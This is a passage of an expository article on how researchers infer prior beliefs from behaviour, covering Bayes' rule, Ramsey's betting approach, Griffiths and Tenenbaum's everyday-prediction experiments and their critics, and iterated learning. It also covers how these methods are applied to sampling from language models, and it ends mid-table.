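# Inferring prior beliefs from behaviour, in people and in language models

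## What a prior is, and why researchers infer it instead of asking

In Bayesian statistics and the psychology that draws on it, a prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses that describes how probable a person thinks each one is before considering the evidence at hand. Researchers can't observe a prior directly, so cognitive scientists infer it from what people predict, choose and judge. Since 2022, researchers have used the same methods on large language models. Inferring a prior requires a theory of how it leads to an answer, and the core of that theory is Bayes' rule.

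Suppose a friend tosses a coin and gets four heads in a row. Anna, who has only just met the friend, starts out giving a probability of 1 in 100 to the hypothesis that the coin has two heads; otherwise, she supposes, it is fair. Ben has lost money to this friend before and starts at 1 in 2. They agree about everything else. A two-headed coin is certain to give four heads, and a fair coin gives them one time in sixteen. These figures, 1 and 1/16, are likelihoods: a likelihood is the probability of a piece of evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior:

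P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Anna's posterior for the two-headed coin is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/16), or about 0.14. Ben's is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/16), or about 0.94. Anna says the coin is fair and Ben says it is two-headed, but neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

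The arithmetic is easier in odds. Four heads are 16 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so they multiply anyone's odds by 16. Anna's odds go from 1:99 to 16:99, and Ben's go from 1:1 to 16:1. Each further head doubles the odds. After the seventh head, Anna's odds are 128:99, so she now agrees with Ben about which hypothesis is more likely.

### From posterior to answer

A person who has a posterior must still choose an answer. For example, a passenger might think her train will be 5, 10 or 30 minutes late, then hear the station announce a signal fault. She believes such announcements are more common when delays are long.

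| Delay | Prior | Likelihood of the announcement | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.40 |
| 10 minutes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.105 | 0.35 |
| 30 minutes | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.25 |

If a friend wants a single number, her best answer depends on her loss function, which is how bad she considers each possible error. If every wrong answer is equally bad, her best answer is the most probable value (the mode), 5 minutes. If the loss is proportional to the size of the error, it is the median, the value that splits the probability in half, which is 10 minutes. If the loss grows with the square of the error, it is the mean, 13 minutes.

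She also needs a response rule, which turns her posterior into an answer. She might always give the number with the lowest expected loss. Or she might say one of the three delays at random, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability, in which case she would say "5" on 40 per cent of such mornings and "30" on 25 per cent. Researchers call an agent that answers in this random way a sampler, and one that always gives the most probable answer a maximiser.

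Changing the prior or the likelihood changes the answer too. A passenger who starts with equal probabilities for the three delays ends with a probability of 0.58 on 30 minutes, and says "30" if she reports the most probable delay. A passenger who thinks stations announce faults equally often whatever the delay learns nothing from the announcement, so her median stays at 5 minutes. A friend who hears only "10 minutes" can therefore infer very little about the speaker's prior.

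### Asking, and reading belief off behaviour

The obvious way to learn someone's prior is to ask for it. Statisticians routinely do this, and call it elicitation, when data are scarce but an expert is available. O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertain Judgements*, give the example of a timber company that is thinking of planting a species it has never grown. The company asks a forestry expert about the average yield per tree on its land. She might give the probability that the average exceeds 45 cubic metres, or she might give quantiles, starting with the median and then the quartiles. To explain what a probability means for a one-off question, the interviewer compares it with rolling a die. She should say one-sixth if she believes something as strongly as she believes that the next throw will be a six. The statistician then fits a probability distribution to the few numbers she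 gives.

Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005), in *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions*, consider an elicitation successful if it represents the expert's opinion faithfully, whether or not the opinion is true. They concede that this leaves them without good data on how well the various methods work, because it is unclear what a person believes without using one of the methods.

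The other approach is to infer beliefs from what people do. Its classic statement is the philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. If someone will pay up to 30 pence, and no more, for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, her degree of belief in rain is 0.3. Ramsey thought this method was sound in principle but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to the rich, some people enjoy gambling while others hate it, and offering a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure.

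His repair was to drop money and use whatever outcomes the person cares about. He first looked for a proposition that she believes to degree one-half and has no stake in. The sign of it is that she prefers outcome A to outcome C, yet does not mind whether she gets A if the proposition is true and C if it is false, or the reverse. Even-chance gambles on that proposition put her outcomes on a scale of value. Now suppose she is indifferent between having B for certain and a gamble that gives A if it rains and C if it stays dry. If a, b and c are the values of the three outcomes, then b = pa + (1 − p)c, and her degree of belief in rain is

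p = (b − c) / (a − c)

Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped interpreting such numbers psychologically and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility (the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability). Whether such numbers should be called beliefs is still disputed.

One reason researchers infer priors instead of asking for them is that people may not have a number in mind until they are asked. Psychological research, as O'Hagan and colleagues summarise it, indicates that people form probability judgements "on the fly", and that the result probably depends heavily on context. For example, a commuter can allow sensibly for late trains for years without being able to write down a distribution of delays.

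People may also have reasons to misreport their beliefs. For example, an engineer who wants a project to go ahead has a motive to understate the probability of failure. Experimenters address this by tying payment to the accuracy of the report. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r and pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. If her real belief is p, her expected penalty is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is smallest when r equals p, so she does best by reporting her real belief. These schemes, called proper scoring rules, assume that the respondent wants more money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that any such assumption is hard to justify for a language model.

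Ramsey also worried that measuring a belief disturbs it. The experimental literature that Yamin and colleagues review supports this to some extent, since eliciting a belief may shape it and can "contaminate" what the person does next.

Inferring a prior from behaviour requires a model of how belief produces behaviour. Suppose Anna changes her answer from "fair" to "trick" at the seventh head. If she always names the more probable hypothesis, her prior odds on "trick" must lie between 1:128 and 1:64, and her prior probability between about 0.8 and 1.5 per cent. This range is narrow for a single change of answer, but it depends entirely on the assumption about how she chooses. If she instead sampled her answers in proportion to their probability, she might have switched at any toss, and the observer would need to watch her through many such games. If she thought a false accusation four times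 as bad as a missed trick, she would have held out until the ninth head, and an observer who assumed she thought the two errors equally bad would have put her prior about four times too low.

Economists usually model an agent as choosing the action with the highest expected utility. A common looser model makes the choice random, with each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, so better actions are more likely but worse ones still happen. Whichever model the researcher uses, the result is a recovered prior, which is the distribution that would explain the behaviour if the model were right, and it may not match any belief the person holds.

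### Preferences, habits and frequencies

Three other things can be mistaken for a prior in the data. One is a preference, which concerns how welcome an outcome is rather than how probable it is. A football fan who bets on her own team at poor odds may judge its chances accurately, but bet anyway because she wants it to win and enjoys having money on it. New evidence can partly separate the two, since news of an injured striker should lower the probability she gives to a win but leave her loyalty unchanged.

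Habits of answering are harder to exclude. Someone who says "seven" whenever asked for a number from one to ten is not expressing a view about the world, and neither is a tired respondent who ticks the top box on every page. Such habits depend on the wording or position of an answer, whereas a prior is about the hypothesis that the answer stands for. If researchers shuffle the boxes, a respondent with a real opinion will still choose the same answer in its new position.

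A prior also differs from a long-run frequency in the world, though a well-informed person's prior may match one. Anna's 1 in 100 is still her prior even if every coin the friend owns has two heads. O'Hagan and colleagues use accident records to put the chance that someone living in England dies on the road in the next year at about 1 in 20,000. If we add the person's age, sex, car, mileage and home town, soon nobody else fits the description and no record applies. We can still ask for the probability, but the answer is a personal probability, a degree of belief.

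### How language models produce answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the running example in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the four words in a toy vocabulary receive probabilities of 0.44 ("all"), 0.33 ("the"), 0.15 ("your") and 0.08 ("that"). The program picks one token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities, and repeats this until it picks a special token that ends the response. A neural network computes the probabilities, and training sets the network's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its output.

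Always picking the most probable token makes the output the same every time. Developers more often sample, and they control the randomness with a setting called temperature. The network first produces a raw score u for each token. The temperature τ divides the scores before the program turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 when the temperature drops to 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1. At 10 it falls to 0.27, close to an even split among the four words. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results, so a researcher who counts answers at that setting sees a sharper distribution than the model's own. Researchers can't adjust the temperature of some recent models. Anthropic's Claude Opus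 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

With some models, researchers can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) did this in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, using a code-breaking puzzle. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, from 0 to 25, and the model has to name the shift. The strings in this experiment were random letters, so they gave no evidence for one shift over another. All three small models tested, from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families, still favoured some shifts, each in its own pattern. The margins of uncertainty were fairly narrow, so the unevenness is a stable feature of the models. It could be a prior about ciphers or a habit of producing certain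 numerals, and researchers cannot tell which from the random strings alone. Cheng and colleagues treat the recovered distribution as a summary of behaviour and do not suppose that the model stores it anywhere.

The text a user types is the prompt. Developers usually put a system prompt before it, hidden from the user, to set the model's role and tone. Both prompts and the conversation so far must fit in the context window, the most text a model can process at once. Claude Opus 4.7 has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to AWS's documentation page *Claude Opus 4.7*. Every token in the window can shift the probabilities of the next, so a model has no answer independent of a prompt, whereas a person might hold an opinion before anyone raises the subject.

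A model may also learn to perform a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and what the model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends. That is convenient for experimenters, who can't reset a human subject in the same way. Yamin and colleagues asked about belief and about action in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other.

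Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. (Engineers also call the quantity that training reduces a "loss", but it measures prediction error, not what an agent stands to lose from a wrong answer.) The later stages are called post-training. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They then use pairs of responses in which a person or another model has preferred one, and raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Finally, they reward correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Models trained this way write out steps of reasoning before they answer.

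After post-training, a model may assign an answer a high probability as much because raters liked that kind of answer as because the training text supports it. Yamin and colleagues warn that this kind of training could also distort the probabilities a model states when asked, systematically putting them at odds with the quantities that govern its decisions.

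## Inferring a prior from people's predictions

An observer could work out Anna's prior from the toss at which she changed her answer, given an assumption about how she chooses. The simplest method in cognitive science extends this to many people and many answers. *Connecting Human and Machine Learning via Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (Griffiths, 2009) describes the method: the researcher builds several models that assume different priors and checks which best matches what people do. The best-known example is an experiment in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006). Griffiths and Tenenbaum told people the amount something had reached so far and asked them to predict its total.

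### The questions

Two groups of undergraduates, 208 and 142 people, filled in a short survey. One question asked them to imagine assessing an insurance case for an 18-year-old man and to predict his life span. In another, a friend reads out her favourite line of poetry and mentions that it is line 5, and the student has to guess the length of the poem. The rest concerned the box-office takings of a film, the reign of a pharaoh, the running time of a film, the career of a member of the US House of Representatives, the baking time of a cake, the time a caller spends on hold, and the length of a marriage. (Researchers later put questions about some of these quantities to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.)

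Each student answered one question about each of five quantities. The starting number varied at random among five values, which for life spans were 18, 39, 61, 83 and 96 years. The instructions were to answer from intuition and not make complicated calculations.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum had to drop the question about marriages because 52 per cent of the students answered "forever". They also threw out answers that were not numbers or were below the starting number. That left 126 to 197 answers for each quantity, or roughly 25 to 40 for each starting number.

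They then collected the real distributions from public websites, including the grosses of 5,302 films, the lengths of 1,000 poems, the baking times in 619 cake recipes and the reigns of 126 pharaohs. This let them work out what someone who knew the distributions and followed Bayes' rule would answer.

### From a prior to a prediction curve

Call the amount so far t and the total x. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that we are equally likely to come across a thing at any point in its course. If the total is x, every t from 0 to x then has the same probability density, 1/x, and a t above x is impossible. By Bayes' rule,

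P(x | t) ∝ P(x) / x, for x of at least t

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by x favours short totals. A 10-line poem and a 100-line poem both have a fifth line, but a line picked at random is ten times as likely to be the fifth in the shorter one.

The model also needs a response rule, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum used the median of the posterior. This choice matters a good deal because, for two of the three families of prior below, the most probable total is t itself. With those priors, someone who predicted the most probable total would always say that the thing was about to end.

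The first family is the power law, in which P(x) is proportional to x^(−g) for some positive exponent g. Small totals are common and enormous ones are rare but not negligible, as with films. Dividing by x gives a posterior proportional to x^(−(g+1)), and integrating this from any value m upwards gives the probability that the total exceeds m, which is (t/m)^g. The median is the m at which this equals one-half:

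m = 2^(1/g) × t

The prediction is a fixed multiple of the amount so far. For the exponent that best fits real film grosses, the multiple is about 1.5 (so g is about 1.71). A film that has taken $6 million should end on about $9 million, and one that has taken $40 million should end on about $60 million. A person who reported the mean of the same posterior would predict about $96 million for the second film, because a few possible blockbusters pull the mean up.

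In the Erlang family, P(x) is proportional to x·exp(−x/b), where b sets the scale. The distribution climbs from zero to a peak and then tails off exponentially. Dividing by x cancels the first factor and leaves exp(−x/b), so the probability that the total exceeds m is exp(−(m − t)/b), and the median is

m = t + b × ln 2

Here the prediction is the amount so far plus a constant, b times ln 2. For the real reigns of pharaohs b is about 9.34 years, and ln 2 is about 0.693, so the constant is about 6.5 years. The prediction for a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years is therefore a total reign of about 17.5 years. The predicted time remaining is the same however long a pharaoh has already ruled.

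The third family is the bell curve, or Gaussian. Its posterior median has no simple formula, but a computer can find it. Life spans, leaving out infant deaths, roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. With that prior, the prediction is 71 for an 18-year-old and 72 for a 39-year-old. Both are a little under 75 because dividing by x favours short lives. The prediction starts to climb only when t gets near the mean, reaching 77 for a man of 61 and 91 for a man of 83.

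| Quantity | Prior | Amount so far → predicted total |
|---|---|---|
| Film gross, $ million | Power law | 1 → 1.5; 6 → 9; 10 → 15; 40 → 60; 100 → 150 |
| Pharaoh's reign, years | Erlang | 1 → 7.5; 3 → 9.5; 7 → 13.5; 11 → 17.5; 23 → 29.5 |
| Life span, years | Bell curve | 18 → 71; 39 → 72; 61 → 77; 83 → 91; 96 → 101 |

The easiest way to tell the families of priors apart is to subtract t from the predicted total and see how the remainder changes as t grows. It grows in proportion to t under a power law, stays the same under an Erlang prior, and shrinks under a bell curve, in this case from 53 years to 5.

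One prediction isn't enough to identify the family of someone's prior. A person who is told 10 and predicts 15 may be multiplying by 1.5 or adding 5. If she is then told 40, she will predict 60 if she is multiplying and 45 if she is adding. Once the family is known, the same predictions can be used to calculate its parameter. If she multiplies by 1.5, g is ln 2 / ln 1.5. If she adds a constant, b is that constant divided by 0.693.

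### Where the answers matched the world

Griffiths and Tenenbaum reported that people's median answers were indistinguishable from the model's predictions for life spans, film running times, film grosses, poem lengths and terms in the House. The curves differed in shape, as the different priors require. The researchers did not tune the model to fit the answers, since the priors came from the websites and the rest of the model was fixed in advance.

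The results also count against a simpler Bayesian model, which uses the same vague prior, proportional to 1/x, for everything. This prior is a power law with g equal to 1, so the model always predicts a total of twice the amount so far. It predicts that an 18-year-old will die at 36 and that a 96-year-old man will live to 192.

Cakes were a harder test because real baking times follow an irregular distribution outside the three families. People's answers were still close to the predictions Griffiths and Tenenbaum computed from the recipes, so people can apparently use a prior that no simple formula describes.

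In all of these cases the researchers started with real-world statistics and checked whether people's answers fitted them. For waiting times they had to infer the distribution from people's answers instead, because specialists disagreed about the true one. Traditional queueing models give it an exponential tail, while several analyses from around that time favoured a power law. Griffiths and Tenenbaum fitted all three families to the students' median answers, and a power law with an exponent of 2.43 came closest. Under this prior, the predicted total wait is 1.33 times the wait so far, so a caller who has been on hold for 3 minutes expects to wait 4 in all, and one on hold for 23 expects about 31.

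This is a recovered prior in the full sense, but it has less support than the others. The fit shows only that a power law did better than two alternatives, and there were no reliable records to compare the prior with.

### The pharaohs

A sceptic could say that the method does not measure beliefs at all. If people's answers match the box-office records, the "belief" inferred from those answers may just restate the records. To answer this objection, we need a case in which people are wrong.

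The students' predictions for pharaohs' reigns had the shape that an Erlang prior implies, but they were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore asked 35 other undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned. The median answer was 30 years. An Erlang distribution with that median has b equal to 17.9, nearly twice the true value. With this prior, the model adds 12.4 years to the reign so far instead of 6.5, so it predicts a total of 23.4 years for a pharaoh who has ruled for 11. These predictions closely matched the first group's.

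The agreement is impressive because the figure of 30 years came from different people answering a different question. Their answers about pharaohs in general explained the first group's predictions about particular pharaohs, which the historical record did not explain. A good fit would have meant much less if the researchers had chosen b to match those predictions.

The students may instead have known the true reigns but reported a cautious upper figure, one that the real total had only a 26 per cent chance of exceeding. They would then also have added 12.4 years. Reporting a different percentile changes the scale of the curve but not its shape, so it is safer to infer the shape. Still, a mistaken belief is the simpler explanation, because otherwise the students would have had to be cautious about pharaohs but not about films or poems, and the second group's 30 years would be a coincidence.

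Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the mistake may have come from reasoning by analogy with modern monarchs, whose reigns also end in death or succession, without allowing for how short lives were in ancient Egypt. People would then have chosen the right family of distributions but misjudged its scale. This would also explain why the students disagreed more about pharaohs than about anything else.

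### The assumed likelihood

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis think the model fits people's predictions less well than it seems to. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013), they point out that anyone can predict that a poem with a 67th line has at least 67 lines. On a graph of predicted totals, those 67 lines make both the model and the participants look more accurate, though the only real prediction is how many lines are left.

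Marcus and Davis redid the comparison on that basis in their *Supplement to "How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?"*, using figures that Griffiths gave them.

| Lines still to come after line… | 2 | 5 | 12 | 32 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' answers | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Model in which every line is equally likely to be the favourite | 9 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
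| Model using real favourite passages | 10 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At line 12 of a poem, the participants predicted a total of 20 lines, while the original model predicts 16. They therefore expected eight further lines, twice as many as the model's four, though the difference is easy to overlook on a graph of totals. The model still gets the rough size of most answers right, but "indistinguishable" is too strong for the poems.

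The last row of the table has a deeper problem, which is that favourite lines are not spread evenly through poems. In the Academy of American Poets' online collection of favourite passages, Marcus and Davis found that these lines tend to come at the beginning or the end, with last lines about twice as common as first lines. So if a friend's favourite is line 32, it is probably near the end of the poem, and the best guess is that only about two lines remain.

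Film takings have a similar problem, since films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so nobody heard a running total as low as $10 million. Most films showing at any moment have already earned most of what they will earn. If the students were thinking of such films, they should have predicted lower totals than they did.

A wrong likelihood leads to a wrong recovered prior. Suppose people assume they are more likely to hear about a film late in its earnings, with probability proportional to the takings so far. The likelihood is then 2t/x² instead of 1/x, and the median becomes 2^(1/(g+1)) × t. If someone predicts 50 per cent more than the takings so far, the exponent recovered from that same prediction is 0.71 instead of 1.71, which would mean she expects far more blockbusters.

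Marcus and Davis conclude that without independent evidence about people's priors, nobody can say whether the Bayesian model is a good one. Their argument is strongest against the claim that people predict optimally, because an optimal predictor has to use the true likelihood. A researcher who only wants to recover priors needs the likelihood that people assume. That may well be the simple one, since few students probably considered where favourite lines fall, though the 2006 experiment did not test this.

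One way to test it is to change the observations and see whether people's predictions change as the likelihood implies. For example, a visitor to a factory walks in at three unrelated moments and finds a machine 10, 25 and 40 minutes into a cycle of fixed but unknown length. Each reading contributes its own factor of 1/x to the likelihood. With a power-law prior and the same exponent of 1.71, she should predict a cycle of 48 minutes, whereas the 40-minute reading alone would give 60. If the cycle were much longer than 48 minutes, she would probably have seen a later stage of it at least once. If she had instead looked at the clock three times during one cycle, the two earlier readings would have added no information to the last one.

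Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Predicting the Future as Bayesian Inference*, ran five experiments on questions of this kind. They tested the effects of prior knowledge, of having several observations, and of whether those observations were independent, using both written descriptions and problems that people experienced directly. People combined prior knowledge with their observations in a way consistent with the Bayesian model, and the results ruled out some simple rules of thumb. For instance, the rule "add half to the last number you heard" would give the factory visitor the same answer whether she had walked in once or three times. These results make the model more credible as an account of how people use evidence, but they don't show what likelihood the students in the 2006 study assumed for poems and films.

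### Individuals and crowds

Every student in the 2006 experiment gave one answer about each quantity, so the prediction curves come from medians over many people. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, argued that the accuracy might come mainly from combining many people's answers. They built a model, called MinK, in which nobody knows a distribution and each person remembers only a few examples, perhaps two. To predict the lifespan of a man who is 50, a person discards any remembered lifespan shorter than 50 years and reports the shortest of the rest. If none is left, the person adds a fixed percentage to 50.

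Someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 will predict 70. Someone who remembers deaths at 14 and 36 has to guess. Neither knows much about life spans, but their memories are random draws from the real distribution, and the median prediction of a large group traces a smooth curve. With two memories per person, MinK reproduced the 2006 results more precisely than the Bayesian model had, as Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) acknowledge in *The Wisdom of Individuals*.

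The two methods give similar answers partly because both favour short totals. People with two memories each report the shorter of the two remembered lifespans, and the Bayesian calculation divides the prior by x. For an 18-year-old, the median answer from a crowd of such people is about 66, not far from the Bayesian prediction of 71.

MinK's predictions get worse as people remember more examples, because the shortest of many examples is nearly always very short. If everyone remembered ten lives, the median prediction for the 18-year-old would drop to 51. MinK's fit also depends heavily on the guessing percentage. All three Bayesian curves approach straight lines when t is large, so a percentage that the modeller can adjust will match them fairly well. Mozer and colleagues found that using one percentage for all the quantities fitted life spans very badly, and they recommended a separate percentage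 for life spans. But a person who knows which percentage suits which quantity already knows something about the distributions.

Even so, the objection holds against the claim that each student had an accurate prior, because one answer per person can't establish that. It also can't establish which response rule the students used, even if they were all Bayesian. If they all had the same posterior, the group's median would be about the same whether each student reported the posterior's median or a random sample from it.

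The objection does little to undermine conclusions about the group's prior. In MinK, the group's curve has roughly the right shape only because the remembered examples come from the real distribution of life spans or film grosses. A researcher who reads a power law off the curve for films has still learned how film grosses are distributed across the students' combined memories. This may be enough for some purposes, such as forecasting how a population will react to news, but it does not show what any one student believes.

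To find that out, researchers have to ask the same person many times. Lewandowsky and colleagues did this, using each answer to set the next question, and their results contradicted MinK. They argue that the results are also evidence against any model in which a person relies on a small, fixed set of examples, whether she reports the shortest, the average or one at random.

The results do not rule out a different kind of few-example model. Suppose a person remembers many films and recalls a new handful each time she is asked for a prediction. She ignores those that earned less than the current film and picks one of the others at random, with probability proportional to 1/x. Her answers will then be approximately random draws from the Bayesian posterior, and this experiment could not distinguish her from someone who consults the whole distribution every time.

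## Iterated learning with people

Iterated learning is a procedure in which each answer becomes the evidence for the next trial. It began as a model of how languages change. Children learn a language from adults who once learned it the same way, so each generation's mistakes become part of what the next one hears, as in the game of telephone.

In *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved that if the learners are Bayesian and a few other conditions hold, the last learner in a long chain chooses each hypothesis with its prior probability, whatever evidence the first learner saw. A researcher can then estimate the prior by counting answers late in the chain, without guessing in advance whether it is a power law, a bell curve or something else.

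### Why the chain settles into the prior

The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher shows the first learner some data.
2. The learner draws a hypothesis at random from her posterior.
3. She, or a computer acting on her answer, generates new data from that hypothesis, each possible result having the probability that the likelihood gives it.
4. The next learner sees only the new data, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

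The "next learner" can be another person or the same person on a later trial.

To prove the result, suppose that at some point in the chain the hypotheses already follow the prior, so that a learner holds hypothesis j with probability P(j). The probability that she generates data d is then the sum of P(d | j) × P(j) over all the hypotheses. This is P(d), the denominator in Bayes' rule. The next learner sees d with that probability and then chooses hypothesis i with probability P(i | d). Her overall probability of choosing i is

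Σ_d P(i | d) × P(d) = Σ_d P(d | i) × P(i) = P(i)

The first equality is Bayes' rule with P(d) multiplied out. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under hypothesis i add up to 1. So if the hypotheses follow the prior at one step, they follow it at every later step, which means the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain.

Each learner's hypothesis depends on the previous learner's but not on any earlier ones, so the sequence is a Markov chain. By a standard theorem, a Markov chain with finitely many states converges to a single stationary distribution from any start, provided that it can get from every state to every other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period. The theorem would not apply to a chain with only two possible languages if they never agreed about anything and their speakers never made errors. A learner who heard one language could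 never conclude that it was the other, so the chain would keep whichever language it started with.

Griffiths and Kalish also point out that this procedure is a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm statisticians already used to draw samples from the joint distribution of several variables. It redraws each variable in turn from its distribution given the current values of the others. For two variables, h and d, with the joint distribution P(h) × P(d | h), it draws h from P(h | d), then d from P(d | h), and so on, just as a chain of learners does. The distribution of the pairs therefore converges to the joint distribution, and the distribution of the hypotheses alone converges to the prior. Other results about Gibbs samplers also apply to the chain, including that the distance from the target distribution shrinks geometrically.

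### Samplers and maximisers

In a simple example of such a chain, a bag contains either 90 per cent red marbles and 10 per cent blue ones (a "red bag") or the reverse (a "blue bag"). Every learner starts with a prior probability of 0.8 that the bag is a red bag. She sees one marble and guesses which kind of bag it came from. The researcher then draws the next learner's marble from a bag of the kind she guessed.

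After a red marble, the posterior for the red bag is 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97. After a blue marble it is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. Suppose the learners are samplers. If the last learner said "red", the next one says "red" with probability 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.31, or about 0.91. If the last one said "blue", the probability is 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.31, or about 0.37. In the long run, the proportion p of learners who say "red" must satisfy

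p = 0.906p + 0.374(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.8, the prior. If the researcher draws the very first marble from a blue bag, the chance of "red" climbs towards 0.8 as follows:

| Learner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of saying "red" | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

If the learners are maximisers instead, they always name the more probable bag. With a prior of 0.8, a blue marble is enough to make the blue bag more probable, so each learner names the colour she sees. One marble in ten is the wrong colour, whichever bag it comes from, so the chain settles at 0.5. With a prior of 0.95, the red bag is still more probable after a blue marble, at 0.68, so everyone says "red" and the chain settles at 1. Every prior between 0.5 and 0.9 leads to 0.5, and every prior above 0.9 leads to 1. A researcher who wrongly assumed that these people were sampling would conclude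 either that they had no preference or that they were certain.

Maximising can also turn a slight preference into a large one. Suppose that half the marbles in both bags are white, and the rest are split between red and blue as before. A white marble gives no evidence, so a maximiser who sees one follows her prior and says "red". By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the chain then settles at 0.92 for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9, so learners who think the red bag slightly more likely produce the same result as learners who think it four times as likely. A chain of samplers would still settle at their prior.

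*Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) also considers learners between these two extremes. Such a learner raises every posterior probability to a power r, rescales the results to add up to 1, and samples from them. At r = 1 she is a sampler, and as r grows she approaches a maximiser. A temperature of 0.5 in a language model corresponds to r = 2. The next table gives the long-run share of "red" answers in the marble game without white marbles, with a prior of 0.8. It covers marbles that point to the right bag 90 per cent of the time and marbles that do so 60 per cent of the time.

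| Learner | 90 per cent reliable | 60 per cent reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler (r = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| r = 2 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| r = 3 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Maximiser | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Even a modest departure from sampling can distort the result, in a direction that depends on the evidence. When the evidence is weak, the chain exaggerates the prior. This is the case that matters for language, because children hear only a limited sample of speech. Kirby and his co-authors used it to argue that a weak bias in individuals could produce a nearly universal feature of human languages.

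Besides posterior sampling, the proof assumes that all learners share one prior, that each learner's assumed likelihood matches the process that generates her data, and that the chain runs long enough.

*When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the likelihoods do not match. Twelve jurors vote in turn, each seeing the previous juror's vote. They all start with a probability of 0.6 that the plaintiff should win, treat the previous vote as a clue that is right 90 per cent of the time, and sample their own votes from their posteriors. But the previous vote adds no new evidence, because all the jurors heard the same evidence in court. In the long run, 67 per cent of the votes are for the plaintiff, rather than 60 per cent. The share would have been 60 per cent if a clerk had secretly reversed one vote in ten before passing it on, because the jurors'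 assumption would then have been correct.

The number of learners needed depends on how informative the data are. With marbles that are 90 per cent reliable, four learners are enough to reduce the distance from the prior to a tenth of its initial value. With marbles that are 99 per cent reliable, it takes 37, because nearly everyone repeats the previous answer. An experimenter who wants to learn about a prior should therefore show people weak evidence.

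### Functions and categories

Psychologists first tried the method on tasks where they already had a good idea of people's biases. In one experiment, a participant saw a horizontal bar and set the height of a vertical bar according to a rule she had to work out. For 50 trials, the screen then showed her the correct height. She did another 50 trials without feedback, and her answers became the "correct" heights for the next participant. The 288 students formed 32 families of nine generations, with one student per generation. Eight families started with heights that rose in a straight line as the horizontal bar got wider, eight with a falling line, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs.

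Of the 32 families, 28 ended with a rising line, three ended with a falling line, and one had not settled. The theory predicts this result, because earlier studies had found that people learn rising lines most easily. Lewandowsky and colleagues, who had run the experiment, later wrote that the starting data did not matter in the long run. The exceptions suggest that people give falling lines some prior probability too, but 32 families are too few to measure how much.

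Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, estimated people's priors on category structures numerically. Participants saw drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small, giving eight possible amoebae. A "species" contained four of the eight, so there were 70 possible species. In the simplest species, one feature decides membership, such as having a black nucleus. Others are defined by two features, or by one feature with an exception. In the two most complex species, any two members have exactly one feature in common.

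On each trial, the participant saw two members of a species and chose which species she thought they came from, out of the 15 that contained both. The computer then drew two members of the species she had chosen and showed them to her on a later trial. Each participant completed six separate chains of ten rounds, mixed with control trials whose examples did not depend on earlier answers. In a second experiment, participants saw three members and chose from five species.

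| Rule for membership | Number of species | Recovered prior, two examples | Recovered prior, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 6 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
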